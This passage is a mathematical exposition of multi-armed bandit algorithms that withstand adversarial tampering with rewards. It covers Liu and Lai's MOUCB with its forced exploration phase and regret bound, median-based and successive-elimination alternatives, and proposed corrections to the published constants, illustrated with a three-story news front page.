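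The learner's average is effectively only as precise as one from N/K pulls. The proof allows for all K groups to err by their maximum in the same direction, although independent errors mostly cancel. It also allows for the rewards to be split equally among the groups, which the attacker can't achieve once N is large because at most A of an arm's rewards can come from the wrong arms.

### Removing the factor K

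A different argument, which Liu and Lai don't use, gives a smaller width in a few lines. It skips the grouping and adds up the noise in the order in which the rewards arrive. Let ε_n be the noise in the n-th reward credited to arm a, measured from the mean of the arm that produced it. In Liu and Lai's model, the attacker chooses the substitute arm before the environment generates the reward, so ε_n has mean zero given everything that has happened up to that choice, whichever arm the attacker picked. A running total of such terms is called a martingale.

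The formal version of the sub-Gaussian assumption says that, given the past, the expected value of exp(λε_n) is at most exp(λ²σ²/2) for every number λ. Applying this to one reward after another gives, for the total S_N = ε_1 + … + ε_N,

E[exp(λS_N)] ≤ exp(Nλ²σ²/2)

If the run ends before the N-th pull of the arm, the missing terms count as zero and the inequality still holds. By Markov's inequality, the probability that S_N is at least Nη is at most exp(−λNη + Nλ²σ²/2). Setting λ = η/σ² minimizes this bound, giving exp(−Nη²/2σ²). The same argument bounds the probability that S_N is at most −Nη, so the average noise is at least η in absolute value with probability at most 2·exp(−Nη²/2σ²), the same bound as for N rewards from a single arm.

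Only K arms now need a share of the failure probability, instead of K² pairs. Giving arm a after N pulls a share of 6δ/(π²KN²) yields the width

√((2σ²/N)·log(π²KN²/(3δ)))

The martingale bound therefore removes the factor K, so K appears only inside the logarithm. Liu and Lai use the same expression for their attacker, who knows where each reward came from. The learner can bound the noise equally tightly without that knowledge. MOUCB's index needs only a width that is valid for all arms and pull counts at once, so this smaller width could replace β, although the constants in the regret bound would need recalculating.

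The argument requires the attacker to act before seeing the possible rewards. If the attacker could look at several and pass the lowest to the algorithm, the noise would no longer have mean zero. The attacker would then be selecting outcomes as well as arms, and the offset (A/N)·R wouldn't cover the additional harm.

A recent result for a related problem has the same form. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, study bandits in which each arm also has m kinds of cost that the learner must keep within limits. The mean costs can change in every round, and C measures their total distance from a fixed set of values. After N pulls of an arm, its observed average cost lies within

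4·√(log(TKm/δ)/N) + C/N + C/T

of its mean cost over the whole run, with high probability. The extra C/T appears because the changes also shift the mean that the learner is trying to estimate. K again appears only inside the logarithm, though every pull may have a different mean. Grouping by mean would be hopeless here, since each pull could form a group of its own. With C known, Stradi and colleagues call this the simple case, and most of their paper deals with an unknown C.

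The table compares the offsets with the two noise widths for a story on the three-story front page, with σ = 0.5 minutes and δ = 0.05. All entries are in minutes.

| Pulls of the story | Offset, 120 swaps | Offset, 28 minutes of changes | Liu and Lai's β | Martingale width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.028 | 0.16 | 0.098 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.0028 | 0.058 | 0.034 |
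| 100,000 | 0.0012 | 0.00028 | 0.020 | 0.012 |

The offset falls in proportion to 1/N, while the noise width falls roughly as 1/√N, so tampering matters more than noise only early in a run. With 120 swaps, β exceeds the offset after a little under 600 pulls.

When the attack budget is large, the offset stays larger than the noise term β for a long time. Liu and Lai tested MOUCB with ten arms, a budget of A = 3,000, σ = 0.1 and means from 0.1 to 1.0. After 6,000 pulls of an arm, the offset for the true range of means is 0.45, while β is 0.027 and the martingale width is 0.009. β equals the offset only after about 1.1 million pulls. Removing K from the noise term therefore matters most when there are many arms and the budget is small.

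### When tampering takes a fixed share of the pulls

Both offsets shrink as N grows because the budget stays fixed. If the attacker instead tampers with a fixed share ρ of an arm's pulls, A grows with N, and the offset for swaps stays at ρ·R even as more data averages out the noise.

On the front page, an attacker could substitute the horoscope in a third of the harbour story's pulls, and the harbour story in a third of the recipe's. Both averages would settle at 1.67 minutes, so they would not separate however many visitors came. Widening the bounds doesn't help in this case, because it adds the same constant to every arm's index and leaves their order unchanged.

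The learner can still identify the best arm from the averages if that arm's lead over each rival is more than twice the offset, because the attacker can at most lower the best arm's average by the offset and raise a rival's by the same amount. With a tenth of the pulls swapped, the offset is 0.1 minutes, well below half the harbour story's lead. The harbour story then stays ahead because of its large lead rather than the amount of data the learner has collected.

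### When a single change can be any size

If the budget limits only the number of false readings, an attacker can shift the average by any amount, even when A = 1. One false reading of minus a million minutes lowers the average of 1,000 readings by about 1,000 minutes, and a more negative one lowers it further.

Statisticians handle such readings with an estimate that ignores the size of extreme values. The simplest is the median, the middle value of the sorted readings. If an attacker alters at most a share s of an arm's readings, with s below one half, the median stays between the (1/2 − s)-quantile and the (1/2 + s)-quantile of the original readings. The p-quantile is the value with a share p of the readings at or below it.

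*Robust Stochastic Bandit Algorithms under Probabilistic Unbounded Adversarial Attack* (Guan, Ji and colleagues, 2020) uses this property to replace the average in UCB. In each round, the attacker can, with probability ρ, add any number to the reward, choosing it based on the rewards so far. The number of altered rewards can therefore grow in proportion to T.

Their main lemma also accounts for random variation in the rewards. Let q be the (1/2 − s)-quantile of an arm's true reward distribution, and let p be the probability that a genuine reward falls between q − x and q. If at most a fraction s of the N observed rewards is false, the observed median is q − x or lower with probability at most exp(−2Np²). A matching bound holds for the upper side. The lemma is useful only if p isn't too small, so genuine rewards have to be reasonably common near the quantile.

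For the regret bound, Guan and colleagues also assume that the best arm's lower quantile exceeds every other arm's upper quantile, and that ρ is below s. If rewards follow bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, it is enough that

ρ < Φ(Δ_min/(4σ)) − 1/2

where Δ_min is the smallest gap and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. If reading times on the front page followed bell curves with σ = 0.5 minutes, the limit would be just under 10 per cent. At that limit, and apart from noise, the attacker could lower the harbour story's median to 1.875 minutes and raise the recipe's to 1.625, which leaves them in the right order.

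When a fixed share s of an arm's readings is false, the median also has a constant bias, here of up to a quarter of the smallest gap. If the attacker can make only A changes in total, each of any size, then s is at most A/N after N pulls of the arm, and the bias shrinks as the arm is pulled more, as it does for swaps.

Replacing the average with the median isn't enough, because the median of a single reading is that reading. If the attacker corrupts the best arm's first pull, which happens with probability ρ, the arm's index becomes hugely negative and UCB never pulls it again. Guan and colleagues show that an earlier median-based algorithm by Kapoor, Patel and Kar fails in this way. Their own algorithm, med-E-UCB, first pulls every arm about b·log G times, where b is a constant and G is the length of a block of rounds. It then adds a few forced pulls at the start of later blocks, so that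 by round t each arm has had about b·log t pulls regardless of its past rewards. With enough readings, the genuine ones outnumber the false ones and the median becomes reliable again. The number of forced pulls and the total regret both grow only as log T.

Unlike MOUCB's guarantee, this one tolerates changes of unlimited size at a constant rate. But the model assumes that attacks occur by chance, independently of which arms the learner has pulled, so the attacker can't save its opportunities for the best arm. An attacker who chooses the rounds can spoil half of the harbour story's readings and drag down its median. With b = 4, the value Guan and colleagues use in their simulations, med-E-UCB makes about 55 forced pulls of each story over a million visitors, so about 28 spoiled readings would be enough. Medians therefore suit random faults and interference, but they don't replace an attack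 budget against someone who watches the learner and chooses when to attack.

The median also has to rank the arms in the same order as the mean. If a few visitors read one story for an hour and most leave at once, that story may have the highest mean and the lowest median. The median is nearly useless for clicks, because stories that attract 3 and 5 per cent of visitors both have a median of zero. Click data rarely needs the median anyway, because each click can be wrong by at most 1, which makes the offset (A/N)·B finite.

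Guan and colleagues tested the method on ten arms with means from 2 to 20 and a standard deviation of 1. Attacks occurred in 12.5 or 30 per cent of the rounds, each subtracting up to 1,800 from the best arm's reward or adding up to 1,800 to another arm's. Over 100,000 rounds, regret grew logarithmically for med-E-UCB and a median-based ε-greedy. It grew linearly for plain UCB, plain ε-greedy, the algorithm of Kapoor, Patel and Kar, and two others designed for adversarial or heavy-tailed rewards. The theorem doesn't cover these runs, because it requires the constant that scales med-E-UCB's uncertainty allowance to be at least 12.5 for such rewards, and the simulations used 4. The 30 per cent attack rate is also above the 19 per cent that the bell-curve condition allows. The algorithm may therefore tolerate more than the theorem guarantees, at least against this one attack.

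The experiment also included trimmed means, which drop the highest fraction α and the lowest fraction α of an arm's N readings and average the rest. If at most αN of the readings are false, every remaining value lies within the range of the genuine readings, so the bias is finite. The trimmed means did much worse than the median, probably because α was set equal to the attack rate. The number of false readings varies by chance and exceeds αN about half the time, and a single remaining false reading with a value in the hundreds can ruin the average. A larger α would leave a margin for this variation, and as α approaches one half, the trimmed mean becomes the median.

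The table gives the largest bias for each kind of attack, and its value for the front page after 1,000 pulls of a story. B is the largest possible error in one false record, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The row for the median assumes normally distributed rewards and ignores noise.

| Attack | Budget unit | Offset after N pulls | Front page, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped arms | A swaps | (A/N)·R | 0.12 minutes for 120 swaps |
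| Altered rewards | Total change C | C/N | 0.028 minutes for 28 minutes |
| False records of limited size | A records | (A/N)·B | 0.028 minutes for 14 records wrong by up to 2.0 |
| Swaps in a fixed share of pulls | Share ρ | ρ·R, constant | 0.10 minutes for a tenth |
| Changes of any size, using the average | A readings | No finite offset | None, even for one reading |
| Changes of any size, using the median | Share s below one half | σ·Φ⁻¹(1/2 + s), constant for fixed s | 0.13 minutes for a tenth |

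## The forced initial exploration phase

The offset for swapped arms, (A/N)·R, contains the range of means R, which the learner doesn't know. The learner can't safely substitute the difference between the highest and lowest observed averages, because the attacker can shrink it. Suppose the site has shown each of the three stories 120 times, and the attacker has replaced 60 of the harbour story's showings with the horoscope and 60 of the horoscope's with the harbour story. Apart from noise, all three averages are now 1.5 minutes. A learner that used the observed difference as R would set the offset to zero despite the 120 swaps.

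MOUCB first collects more data than the attacker can distort. It pulls every arm 2A times before it starts to choose by index. This forced exploration takes 2AK rounds, and in each one the algorithm pulls the arm with the fewest pulls so far, so the arms take turns and the rewards don't affect the order. With a budget of 120 swaps, the site shows each story 240 times, to 720 visitors in all.

### Why 2A pulls are enough

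Suppose rewards have no noise, two arms have means that differ by 1, and an attacker can make A = 100 swaps. After 100 pulls of each arm, the attacker can have replaced every pull of the better arm with a pull of the worse one, which makes the two observed averages equal. After 200 pulls of each, the same 100 swaps lower the better arm's average by only 0.5. Using 50 swaps on each arm also leaves a difference of 0.5, because it lowers the better arm's average by 0.25 and raises the worse arm's by 0.25. Doubling the observed difference therefore gives the learner at least 1, the true difference between the means.

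Liu and Lai prove the general version as Lemma 5. Let O be the best arm and W the worst. Let C_O and C_W be the numbers of swaps the attacker makes, over the whole run, in rounds when the learner has chosen O and W respectively. Both count toward the same budget, so C_O + C_W is at most A. Let m_O be the average true mean of the arms that actually produced O's rewards, which is what the learner's average for O would be without noise. m_W is defined the same way for W.

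Each swap lowers one of O's N_O terms by at most R, and N_O is at least 2A after the phase, so

m_O ≥ μ_O − R·C_O/(2A)

The same reasoning for the worst arm, whose average the attacker can only raise, gives

m_W ≤ μ_W + R·C_W/(2A)

Since μ_O − μ_W = R, subtracting the second line from the first leaves

m_O − m_W ≥ R − R·(C_O + C_W)/(2A) ≥ R/2

The learner sees μ̂_O and μ̂_W, which include noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's noise stays within its noise width in every round. Then m_O is below μ̂_O + β(N_O), and m_W is above μ̂_W − β(N_W), so

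R/2 ≤ μ̂_O − μ̂_W + β(N_O) + β(N_W)

The learner doesn't know which arms are O and W. It therefore calculates the right-hand side for every pair of arms and takes the largest result, which can't be smaller than the one for O and W. Doubling gives the bound that MOUCB uses:

R ≤ 2·max_{i,j} {μ̂_i − μ̂_j + β(N_i) + β(N_j)}

The bound holds in every round after the phase, no matter when the attacker makes the swaps, because C_O and C_W already include any swaps saved for later and the pull counts never decrease.

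An attacker might also try to inflate the estimate to make the learner explore longer than necessary. This has little effect because every reward comes from a real arm, so no two noise-free averages can differ by more than R. Each observed average is off by at most one noise width, and the formula adds another noise width for each arm. After the phase, no noise width exceeds β(2A), so the learner's bound is at most 2R + 8β(2A).

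On the front page, β is 0.31 minutes after 240 showings. If nobody attacks and every average equals the true mean, the learner's bound on R is 2·(1.0 + 0.31 + 0.31), or about 3.2 minutes, while the true R is 1.0. In Liu and Lai's ten-arm test, with A = 3,000 and much less noise, the same calculation gives a bound of 1.9 when the true R is 0.9. Nearly all of that excess comes from the doubling.

In the front-page example, the factor of two is no more cautious than necessary, apart from noise, because the recipe's mean lies midway between the other two and the attacker can leave that story's rewards unchanged. With other means, the factor can be more cautious than necessary. To halve the observed range in the ten-arm test after 6,000 pulls of each arm, the attacker would have to lower the averages of the three best arms and raise those of the three worst, which takes about 5,300 swaps, far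 more than the budget of 3,000. But the learner can't rely on this, because the spread of the means is unknown.

### What the phase costs

Every bad arm gets 2A pulls, and each pull of arm a loses Δ_a, so the phase adds regret of

2A·Σ_a Δ_a

On the front page that is 240·(0.5 + 1.0), or 360 minutes of reading, and in the ten-arm test it is 27,000 units of reward. If someone attacks, the swaps also reduce reading time. Liu and Lai define regret by the rewards the learner actually receives, so each swap that shows the horoscope instead of the harbour story adds a minute of regret. Over the whole run, the swaps can add at most A·R, which is 120 minutes here.

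The phase also has to fit within the run. Liu and Lai's regret theorem requires T to be at least 2AK. A site with ten stories and 10,000 visitors therefore can't use a budget above 500, and with a budget of exactly 500 the run would end before the site began to favour any story.

### Choosing the length of the phase

Liu and Lai consider only 2A pulls per arm. Their proof also works for cA pulls with any c above 1, although neither this extension nor the comparison that follows is in their paper. Replacing 2A with cA in the proof gives

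m_O − m_W ≥ R·(1 − 1/c)

so the learner has to multiply the largest observed difference, noise widths included, by c/(c − 1) instead of 2. The factor is 3 for c = 1.5, 1.5 for c = 3 and 1.25 for c = 5. A longer phase costs more at the start, but the offset is smaller in every later round.

To see which effect is larger, ignore noise and suppose that nobody attacks. An arm's index is then its true mean plus its offset, and the best arm soon has so many pulls that its offset is close to zero. The learner stops pulling arm a once that arm's offset has fallen to Δ_a. Over the whole run it pulls arm a either

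cA or A·(c/(c − 1))·(R/Δ_a)

times, whichever is larger. The worst arm has Δ_a = R, and for that arm the two numbers are equal when c = 2. A phase of 2A pulls per arm therefore collects exactly as much data on the worst arm as the learner needs to drop it. With only two arms there is no other bad arm, so c = 2 minimizes regret.

Arms with smaller gaps need more pulls after the phase. A larger c avoids some of these pulls but adds unnecessary pulls of the worst arms. If n arms are close to the best and one is far below, the best c is about 1 + √n. With eight arms near the top, this gives c = 3.8 and about 19 per cent less regret than c = 2. In Liu and Lai's test, where the means are evenly spaced, the best c is about 2.5 and reduces regret by only 7 per cent. The reductions are limited because the factor can fall from 2 toward 1 but not below 1.

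Noise is another reason for a longer phase, because the learner also multiplies the noise widths by c/(c − 1), and a longer phase reduces both the factor and the widths. The table gives approximate regret on the front page without an attack, for A = 120 and a million visitors, assuming that every observed average equals the true mean. The last column includes Liu and Lai's β, with σ = 0.5 minutes and δ = 0.05.

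| c | Showings of each story in the phase | Factor | Regret in the phase | Total regret, noise widths ignored | Total regret, noise widths included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 180 | 3 | 270 minutes | 720 minutes | 1,170 minutes |
| 2 | 240 | 2 | 360 | 480 | 850 |
| 3 | 360 | 1.5 | 540 | 540 | 720 |
| 5 | 600 | 1.25 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

Without noise widths, c = 2 is the best choice for this site, and with them c = 3 gives about 15 per cent less regret. Shortening the phase to 1.5A increases regret in both columns, because the larger offset adds far more regret than the shorter phase removes. A designer with a large budget and little noise can keep Liu and Lai's 2A. A value of c nearer 3 makes sense when the budget is small, so that noise dominates, or when many arms are probably close to the best. If c is much larger than 3, the site collects data on bad arms that it doesn't need.

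The learner can also lower the factor after the phase, because the same proof allows a factor of n/(n − A) once every arm has at least n pulls. On the front page, a site that began with c = 2 could lower the factor to 1.5 once it had shown every story at least 360 times. This adds no regret, and it reduces the loss from a phase that was too short.

### When the learner can skip the phase

The phase serves only to make the estimate of R reliable. A designer who already has an upper limit U on R can use U in the offset and let the learner choose by index after one pull of each arm. If all the true means lie between 0 and 1, then U = 1 and the offset is A/N. For swaps, only the means need to lie in this range, since individual rewards affect the noise but not the bias.

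The A/N term makes the learner explore without a fixed schedule. An arm with fewer than A pulls has an offset above 1, which is more than the difference between any two true means. A heavily pulled arm has almost no offset, so, noise aside, the learner can't settle on it while another arm has fewer than A pulls, however bad the attacker has made the other arm look.

Using a known limit U instead of forced exploration reduces regret if U is less than twice the true range R, and increases it if U is larger. With no attack and no noise, the learner that uses U pulls arm a about A·U/Δ_a times, which adds about A·U to its regret for each bad arm. MOUCB with c = 2 adds 2A·R for each.

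An editor may well know a tight enough limit for reading times, but a limit for click rates is harder to choose. If two stories attract 3 and 5 per cent of visitors, R is 0.02, and a designer who uses U = 1 because rates lie between 0 and 1 makes the offset fifty times too large. MOUCB's estimate would be about 0.04 plus a noise term. That term may be much larger than 0.04 at first, which would reduce MOUCB's advantage over using U = 1. An operator who knows that no story has ever attracted more than a tenth of visitors could use U = 0.1, provided that this stays true during the run.

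*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) uses a known reward range in a harder problem, where each action also affects the situation the learner faces next. The total reward in one episode can't exceed a known number H. Given a limit c̄ on the total corruption, the learner runs a standard optimistic algorithm, UCBVI, and adds c̄·H²/N to its uncertainty allowance, where N is the number of times it has tried that action in that situation. It caps the allowance at H, since a larger one would add no information. The regret bound includes a term proportional to c̄·log T for every combination of situation and action, so the regret added by the protection again grows in proportion to c̄ and to the number of combinations.

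When the attacker alters rewards, the offset C/N doesn't involve R, and the budget-based algorithm of Wang and colleagues uses it from the start, with no forced phase. The algorithm still has to try bad arms many times, because regret of order K·C is unavoidable against an attacker who acts after seeing the learner's choice, as they prove.

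## The maximum-offset index and its regret bound

By the end of the forced phase, the learner can bound both the noise in every average and the range of means R. MOUCB uses both bounds to compute an index for each arm and then, like UCB, pulls the arm with the largest index in every round. Liu and Lai prove that MOUCB pulls a bad arm only a limited number of times, whatever an attacker within the budget does.

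### The algorithm

The designer supplies the attack budget A, the noise level σ and a permitted failure probability δ of at most 1/3. MOUCB then runs as follows.

1. Pull every arm 2A times, in turn, whatever the rewards.
2. For every arm i, calculate the noise width β(N_i) from its number of pulls so far.
3. Find the largest value of μ̂_i − μ̂_j + β(N_i) + β(N_j) over all pairs of arms i and j. Call it M.
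4. Give each arm a the index μ̂_a + β(N_a) + (2A/N_a)·M.
5. Pull the arm with the largest index, add the reward to that arm's record, and return to step 2.

In step 3, the learner can find M in one pass through the arms, without comparing every pair, because M is the highest value of μ̂_i + β(N_i) minus the lowest value of μ̂_j − β(N_j).

The second term of the index, β(N_a), allows for an unlucky run of rewards, and the third allows for tampering. The third term is the offset (A/N_a)·R from earlier, with 2M in place of the unknown R, because the forced phase guarantees that R is at most 2M. M includes the noise widths because chance can also make the observed averages lie closer together than the true means.

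M is the same for every arm, so the tampering allowance differs between arms only through N_a. An arm with 1,000 pulls gets a tenth of the allowance of an arm with 100. This pushes the learner back toward arms with few pulls, whose estimates an attacker could have distorted most.

### One index by hand

In this example, the three-story front page has A = 120, σ = 0.5 minutes and δ = 0.05. The forced phase has just ended, so each story has 240 showings and a noise width of 0.31 minutes. The attacker has used all 120 swaps to show the horoscope in place of the harbour story. Half of the harbour story's readings are therefore false, and with a little bad luck its average is 1.45 minutes. The recipe averages 1.55 minutes and the horoscope 1.00.

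The recipe and the horoscope are furthest apart, so

M = 1.55 − 1.00 + 0.31 + 0.31 = 1.17

With 240 showings, 2A/N_a is exactly 1, and the harbour story's index is

1.45 + 0.31 + 1.17 = 2.93

The recipe's index is 3.03 and the horoscope's is 2.48. The attack has lowered the harbour story's average to more than half a minute below its true mean of 2.0, but the story's index is still well above 2.0.

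The site shows the recipe next. Each showing shrinks the recipe's two allowances, and if its average stays at 1.55, the harbour story has the larger index after about 20 showings. Plain UCB, given the same record, would show the recipe about 400 more times before returning to the harbour story. The attacker has no swaps left, so every new harbour reading is genuine and that story's average begins to recover.

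### Why a bad arm gets few pulls

The proof assumes that every arm's noise stays within its noise width throughout the run, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. As before, O is the best arm, and m_a is the average true mean of the arms that produced the rewards credited to arm a.

It first shows that the best arm's index never falls below its true mean. The attacker can lower m_O by at most the offset, so μ_O ≤ m_O + (A/N_O)·R. Noise can separate m_O from the observed average by at most β(N_O), and R is at most 2M. Putting these together gives

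μ_O ≤ μ̂_O + β(N_O) + (2A/N_O)·M

The right-hand side is the best arm's index.

Next comes a limit on how high a bad arm's index can be. A swap can raise the mean behind one of arm a's rewards by at most Δ_a, because no arm is better than the best one. The observed average is therefore at most μ_a + (A/N_a)·Δ_a + β(N_a). The index adds another β(N_a) and the tampering allowance, and Lemma 5, the result behind the forced phase, also says that 2M is at most 2R + 8β(2A). Arm a's index is then at most

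μ_a + 2β(N_a) + (A/N_a)·(Δ_a + 2R + 8β(2A))

MOUCB pulls arm a only if its index is at least as large as the best arm's, and so at least μ_O. Subtracting μ_a from both sides gives the condition for a pull:

Δ_a ≤ 2β(N_a) + (A/N_a)·(Δ_a + 2R + 8β(2A))

The first term on the right allows for noise and the second for tampering. Both shrink as MOUCB pulls arm a more often, while the gap on the left stays fixed. Once their sum drops below the gap, MOUCB stops pulling the arm.

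Liu and Lai point out that the problem can also be seen as a bandit whose arms' means move among K fixed values in at most A rounds. The guarantee therefore also covers accidents, such as a faulty page server that sometimes delivers the wrong story.

### Theorem 3

Solving the condition for N_a limits the number of pulls, and multiplying by Δ_a turns pulls into regret. Liu and Lai's Theorem 3 states the result. If A is a valid budget, δ is at most 1/3 and T is at least 2AK, then with probability at least 1 − δ the regret after T rounds is at most

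Σ_{a≠O} max{ (8σ²K/Δ_a)·log(π²T²/(3δ)), A·(Δ_a + 2R + 8·√((σ²K/A)·log(4π²A²/(3δ)))) }

The first entry in the maximum comes from noise and the second from the attack budget. The long square root is β(2A) written out. The theorem needs no separate term for the forced phase, because the second entry already accounts for more than 3A pulls of each bad arm and the phase uses only 2A. Liu and Lai summarize the bound as O(max{log T, A}).

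### Two corrections

The last step of the published proof does not follow. A pull requires the gap to be at most the sum of two allowances, but the theorem's constants would require it to be at most the larger of the two. Suppose the recipe, with its gap of 0.5 minutes, has a noise allowance of 0.3 and a tampering allowance of 0.3. Neither reaches 0.5, so under the printed limit the site would no longer pull the recipe. But their sum is 0.6, so the condition still permits a pull.

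The sum implies only that the larger allowance is at least half the gap. The noise allowance falls roughly as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many pulls, and the constant 8 becomes 32. The tampering allowance falls as 1/N, so halving it takes twice as many pulls, and A becomes 2A. These constants are simple but not the best possible. Solving the inequality exactly gives at most 2.62 times the printed number of pulls, plus one for the last pull.

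The proof in the journal version's appendix and the one in Liu and Lai's preprint both end with 8 and A. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Sequential Decision Making Algorithms* (Liu, 2024) repeats the theorem with the same constants. The printed bound may still be true, since the proof is loose elsewhere; for example, it assumes the attacker can spend the whole budget on every arm at once. But as written, the proof establishes only the larger constants, which don't change how the bound grows with T and A.

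The other correction is to add A·R to the bound. Liu and Lai define regret by the rewards the learner receives, but the proof sums only the gaps of the arms the learner chose, so it omits the loss from the swaps themselves.

With both corrections, the bound is

A·R + Σ_{a≠O} max{ (32σ²K/Δ_a)·log(π²T²/(3δ)), 2A·(Δ_a + 2R + 8β(2A)) }

again leaving out one last pull of each bad arm.

### Choosing δ

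Liu and Lai also define regret as an expectation, which is a single number for a given algorithm and attack, yet the theorem holds "with probability at least 1 − δ". The definition and the theorem are consistent if regret instead means the loss in a single run, added up from the true means of the arms that produced the rewards. The theorem then limits that loss in all but a fraction δ of runs and gives no limit for the rest. With δ = 0.05 and a million visitors, those remaining runs could add as much as 0.05·T·R, or 50,000 minutes, to the expected regret, which is far more than the theorem's bound.

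Setting δ to 1/T solves this, because the bad runs can then add at most R, which is one minute here, to the expected regret. The smaller δ makes the logarithms larger, which raises the corrected bound for the front page from about 2,960 minutes to about 3,660. A designer who cares about average performance over many sites or runs should accept that increase.

The choice of δ also explains the log T. MOUCB's noise width depends on the number of pulls, not on the round, and log T enters the proof only when Liu and Lai replace N_a with the larger number t. Without that replacement, the condition for a pull doesn't depend on time. For δ = 0.05, it allows about 2,210 showings of the recipe and about 980 of the horoscope, whether the site has a million visitors or a trillion. Regret therefore stops growing in 95 per cent of runs. The logarithm returns when δ shrinks with T, which is necessary to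 keep the expected regret small.

Plain UCB's allowance for an arm grows while the arm goes unplayed, but the noise width in MOUCB doesn't. If an attacker exceeds the budget and drives the harbour story's index below the recipe's true mean, the site may never show the story again, whereas after a successful attack on UCB the story would return after an exponentially long wait. This is another reason to set the budget with some margin.

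### How the bound grows with the budget

The table gives both versions of the bound for the front page, in minutes, with a million visitors and δ = 0.05.

| Attack budget A | Theorem 3 as printed | With both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 12 swaps | 570 | 2,300 |
| 120 | 1,250 | 2,960 |
| 1,200 | 8,730 | 18,700 |
| 12,000 | 73,500 | 159,000 |

A budget of 12 is slightly below log T, which is 13.8. At that size, the noise entry in the maximum is the larger one for both bad stories, so the budget hardly affects the bound. Raising the budget from 12 to 120 adds less than a third to the corrected figure. Regret stays logarithmic when the budget A is of order log T, because neither entry then grows faster than log T.

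The corrected bound rises by a factor of 8.5 when the budget grows from 1,200 swaps to 12,000. For large budgets, each further unit of A adds about 12 minutes, made up of 2·(Δ_a + 2R) for each of the two bad stories and R for the swap itself. At 12,000 swaps the guarantee is still useful, because it is below the 500,000 minutes that always showing the recipe would lose. It stops being useful at much larger budgets. With 100,000 swaps, which the condition on T still permits, even the printed bound exceeds 500,000 minutes.

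The bound moves from flat to linear in A more gradually than the summary O(max{log T, A}) suggests. The summary omits the tampering entry's 8A·β(2A) term because it grows only about as fast as √(A·log A). At moderate budgets the term is still large, making up half of the entry for the recipe with A = 120.

The same group later applied the idea to dueling bandits, in which the learner compares two arms at a time and sees only which one wins. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dueling Bandit*, widen every upper confidence bound by a term that depends on A, now the number of comparisons the attacker can flip. They state a regret of order K²·log T + A·√(log T), so in their bound each flip the attacker is allowed adds slightly more regret in a longer run.

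### The number of arms

Liu and Lai's summary also leaves out K, which matters a lot on a site with many stories. The noise entry contains a factor K, and the theorem adds up K − 1 such entries, so for fixed gaps the noise part of the bound grows as K²·log T, compared with K·log T for plain UCB. The tampering part grows as K·A·R plus a smaller term of order K^(3/2)·√(A·log A). The K·A·R term arises because the learner must protect every arm against the whole budget.

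Suppose the site adds 27 stories, each as good as the recipe, and keeps A = 120, so it now has 29 bad stories instead of two. Over a million visitors, the corrected bound rises from 2,960 minutes to about 435,000. That is nearly as much as the site would lose by always showing the recipe, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing for a site of this size.

Most of this increase comes from the factor K under the root in β, which the martingale argument showed to be unnecessary. Replacing β in the index with the martingale width leaves every step of the proof intact. The first entry of the corrected bound becomes

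(32σ²/Δ_a)·log(π²KT²/(3δ))

and β(2A) in the second becomes the martingale width after 2A pulls. For three stories, the bound falls from 2,960 minutes to about 2,150. For thirty, it falls from 435,000 to about 28,600. What remains grows roughly in proportion to the number of bad stories. The change affects one line of code, and a designer with more than a handful of arms has no reason to use the wider β.

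## Discarding arms with widened confidence intervals

MOUCB uses its allowances for noise and tampering to rank the arms in every round. In active arm elimination, also called successive elimination, a learner instead uses such allowances to remove arms one at a time. It pulls all the remaining arms equally often and discards an arm once its whole confidence interval lies below the leader's.

In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) widened the confidence intervals to cover a known corruption budget. They used the corruption model, in which the attacker commits to the corruption before the learner chooses an arm. Wang and colleagues later analysed the method against an attacker who acts after the choice, and called it SE-WR, for successive elimination with wide confidence radius.

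### The discard rule

SE-WR assumes rewards between 0 and 1. In each pass it pulls every surviving arm once, so after N passes all the survivors have N pulls and the same interval half-width. This is the allowance given earlier for altered rewards:

w(N) = √(log(2KT/δ)/N) + C/N

It then discards every arm k for which

μ̂_k < μ̂_max − 2·w(N)

where μ̂_max is the highest observed average among the survivors.

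The formula works in minutes on the three-story front page because σ = 0.5 minutes gives the same noise bound as rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose the budget is 28 minutes, δ = 0.05 and the site has a million visitors. If nobody attacks and every average equals the true mean, the site discards the horoscope after 168 showings of each story and the recipe after 497, then shows only the harbour story.

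With probability at least 1 − δ, every average stays within w(N) of its true mean. The best arm's average is then at least μ_O − w(N), and no other average exceeds μ_O + w(N), so the rule never discards the best arm.

This argument holds regardless of when the attacker decides, because tampering can't move an average by more than C/N in either model and the learner makes no random choices that a late attacker could wait to see. Any upper bound on C′, the total in the corruption model, is also an upper bound on C, because the largest change prepared in a round is at least as large as the change to the arm the learner pulled.

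### From pulls to regret

The average of a bad arm with gap Δ is at most its true mean plus w(N), and the leader's average is at least μ_O − w(N). The observed difference is therefore at least Δ − 2w(N), and the rule discards the arm once w(N) is below Δ/4.

Wang and colleagues allow each part of w(N) half of that amount, Δ/8. The noise part is small enough after 64·log(2KT/δ)/Δ² pulls, and the tampering part after 8C/Δ. The learner therefore discards the arm after at most about

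64·log(2KT/δ)/Δ² + 8C/Δ

pulls. (Their lemma prints 6C/Δ where the proof has 8C/Δ. The smaller number is also sufficient, because the noise term is generous.)

Each pull loses Δ, so the arm adds at most

64·log(2KT/δ)/Δ + 8C

to the regret. Over all arms, the regret is of order Σ_a log(KT/δ)/Δ_a + K·C, and the second term has the order that no algorithm can avoid under attack.

The earlier bound of Lykouris and colleagues had an attack term of C/Δ per arm instead of C. The algorithm was the same, but the analysis required 64·(log(2KT/δ) + C)/Δ² pulls, which divides both the noise term and the attack budget C by Δ². After that many pulls, tampering can shift an average by at most Δ²/64, but a shift of Δ/8 would be small enough. The noise term must be divided by Δ² because noise in an average shrinks as 1/√N. The effect of tampering shrinks as 1/N, so dividing C by Δ would have been enough.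 If two stories attract 5 and 3 per cent of visitors, the gap is 0.02, and a budget of 28 false clicks adds 1,400 clicks to the old bound and 28 to the new one, ignoring constants.

As with MOUCB, the budget still adds regret when nobody tampers, a drawback that Lykouris and colleagues themselves pointed out.

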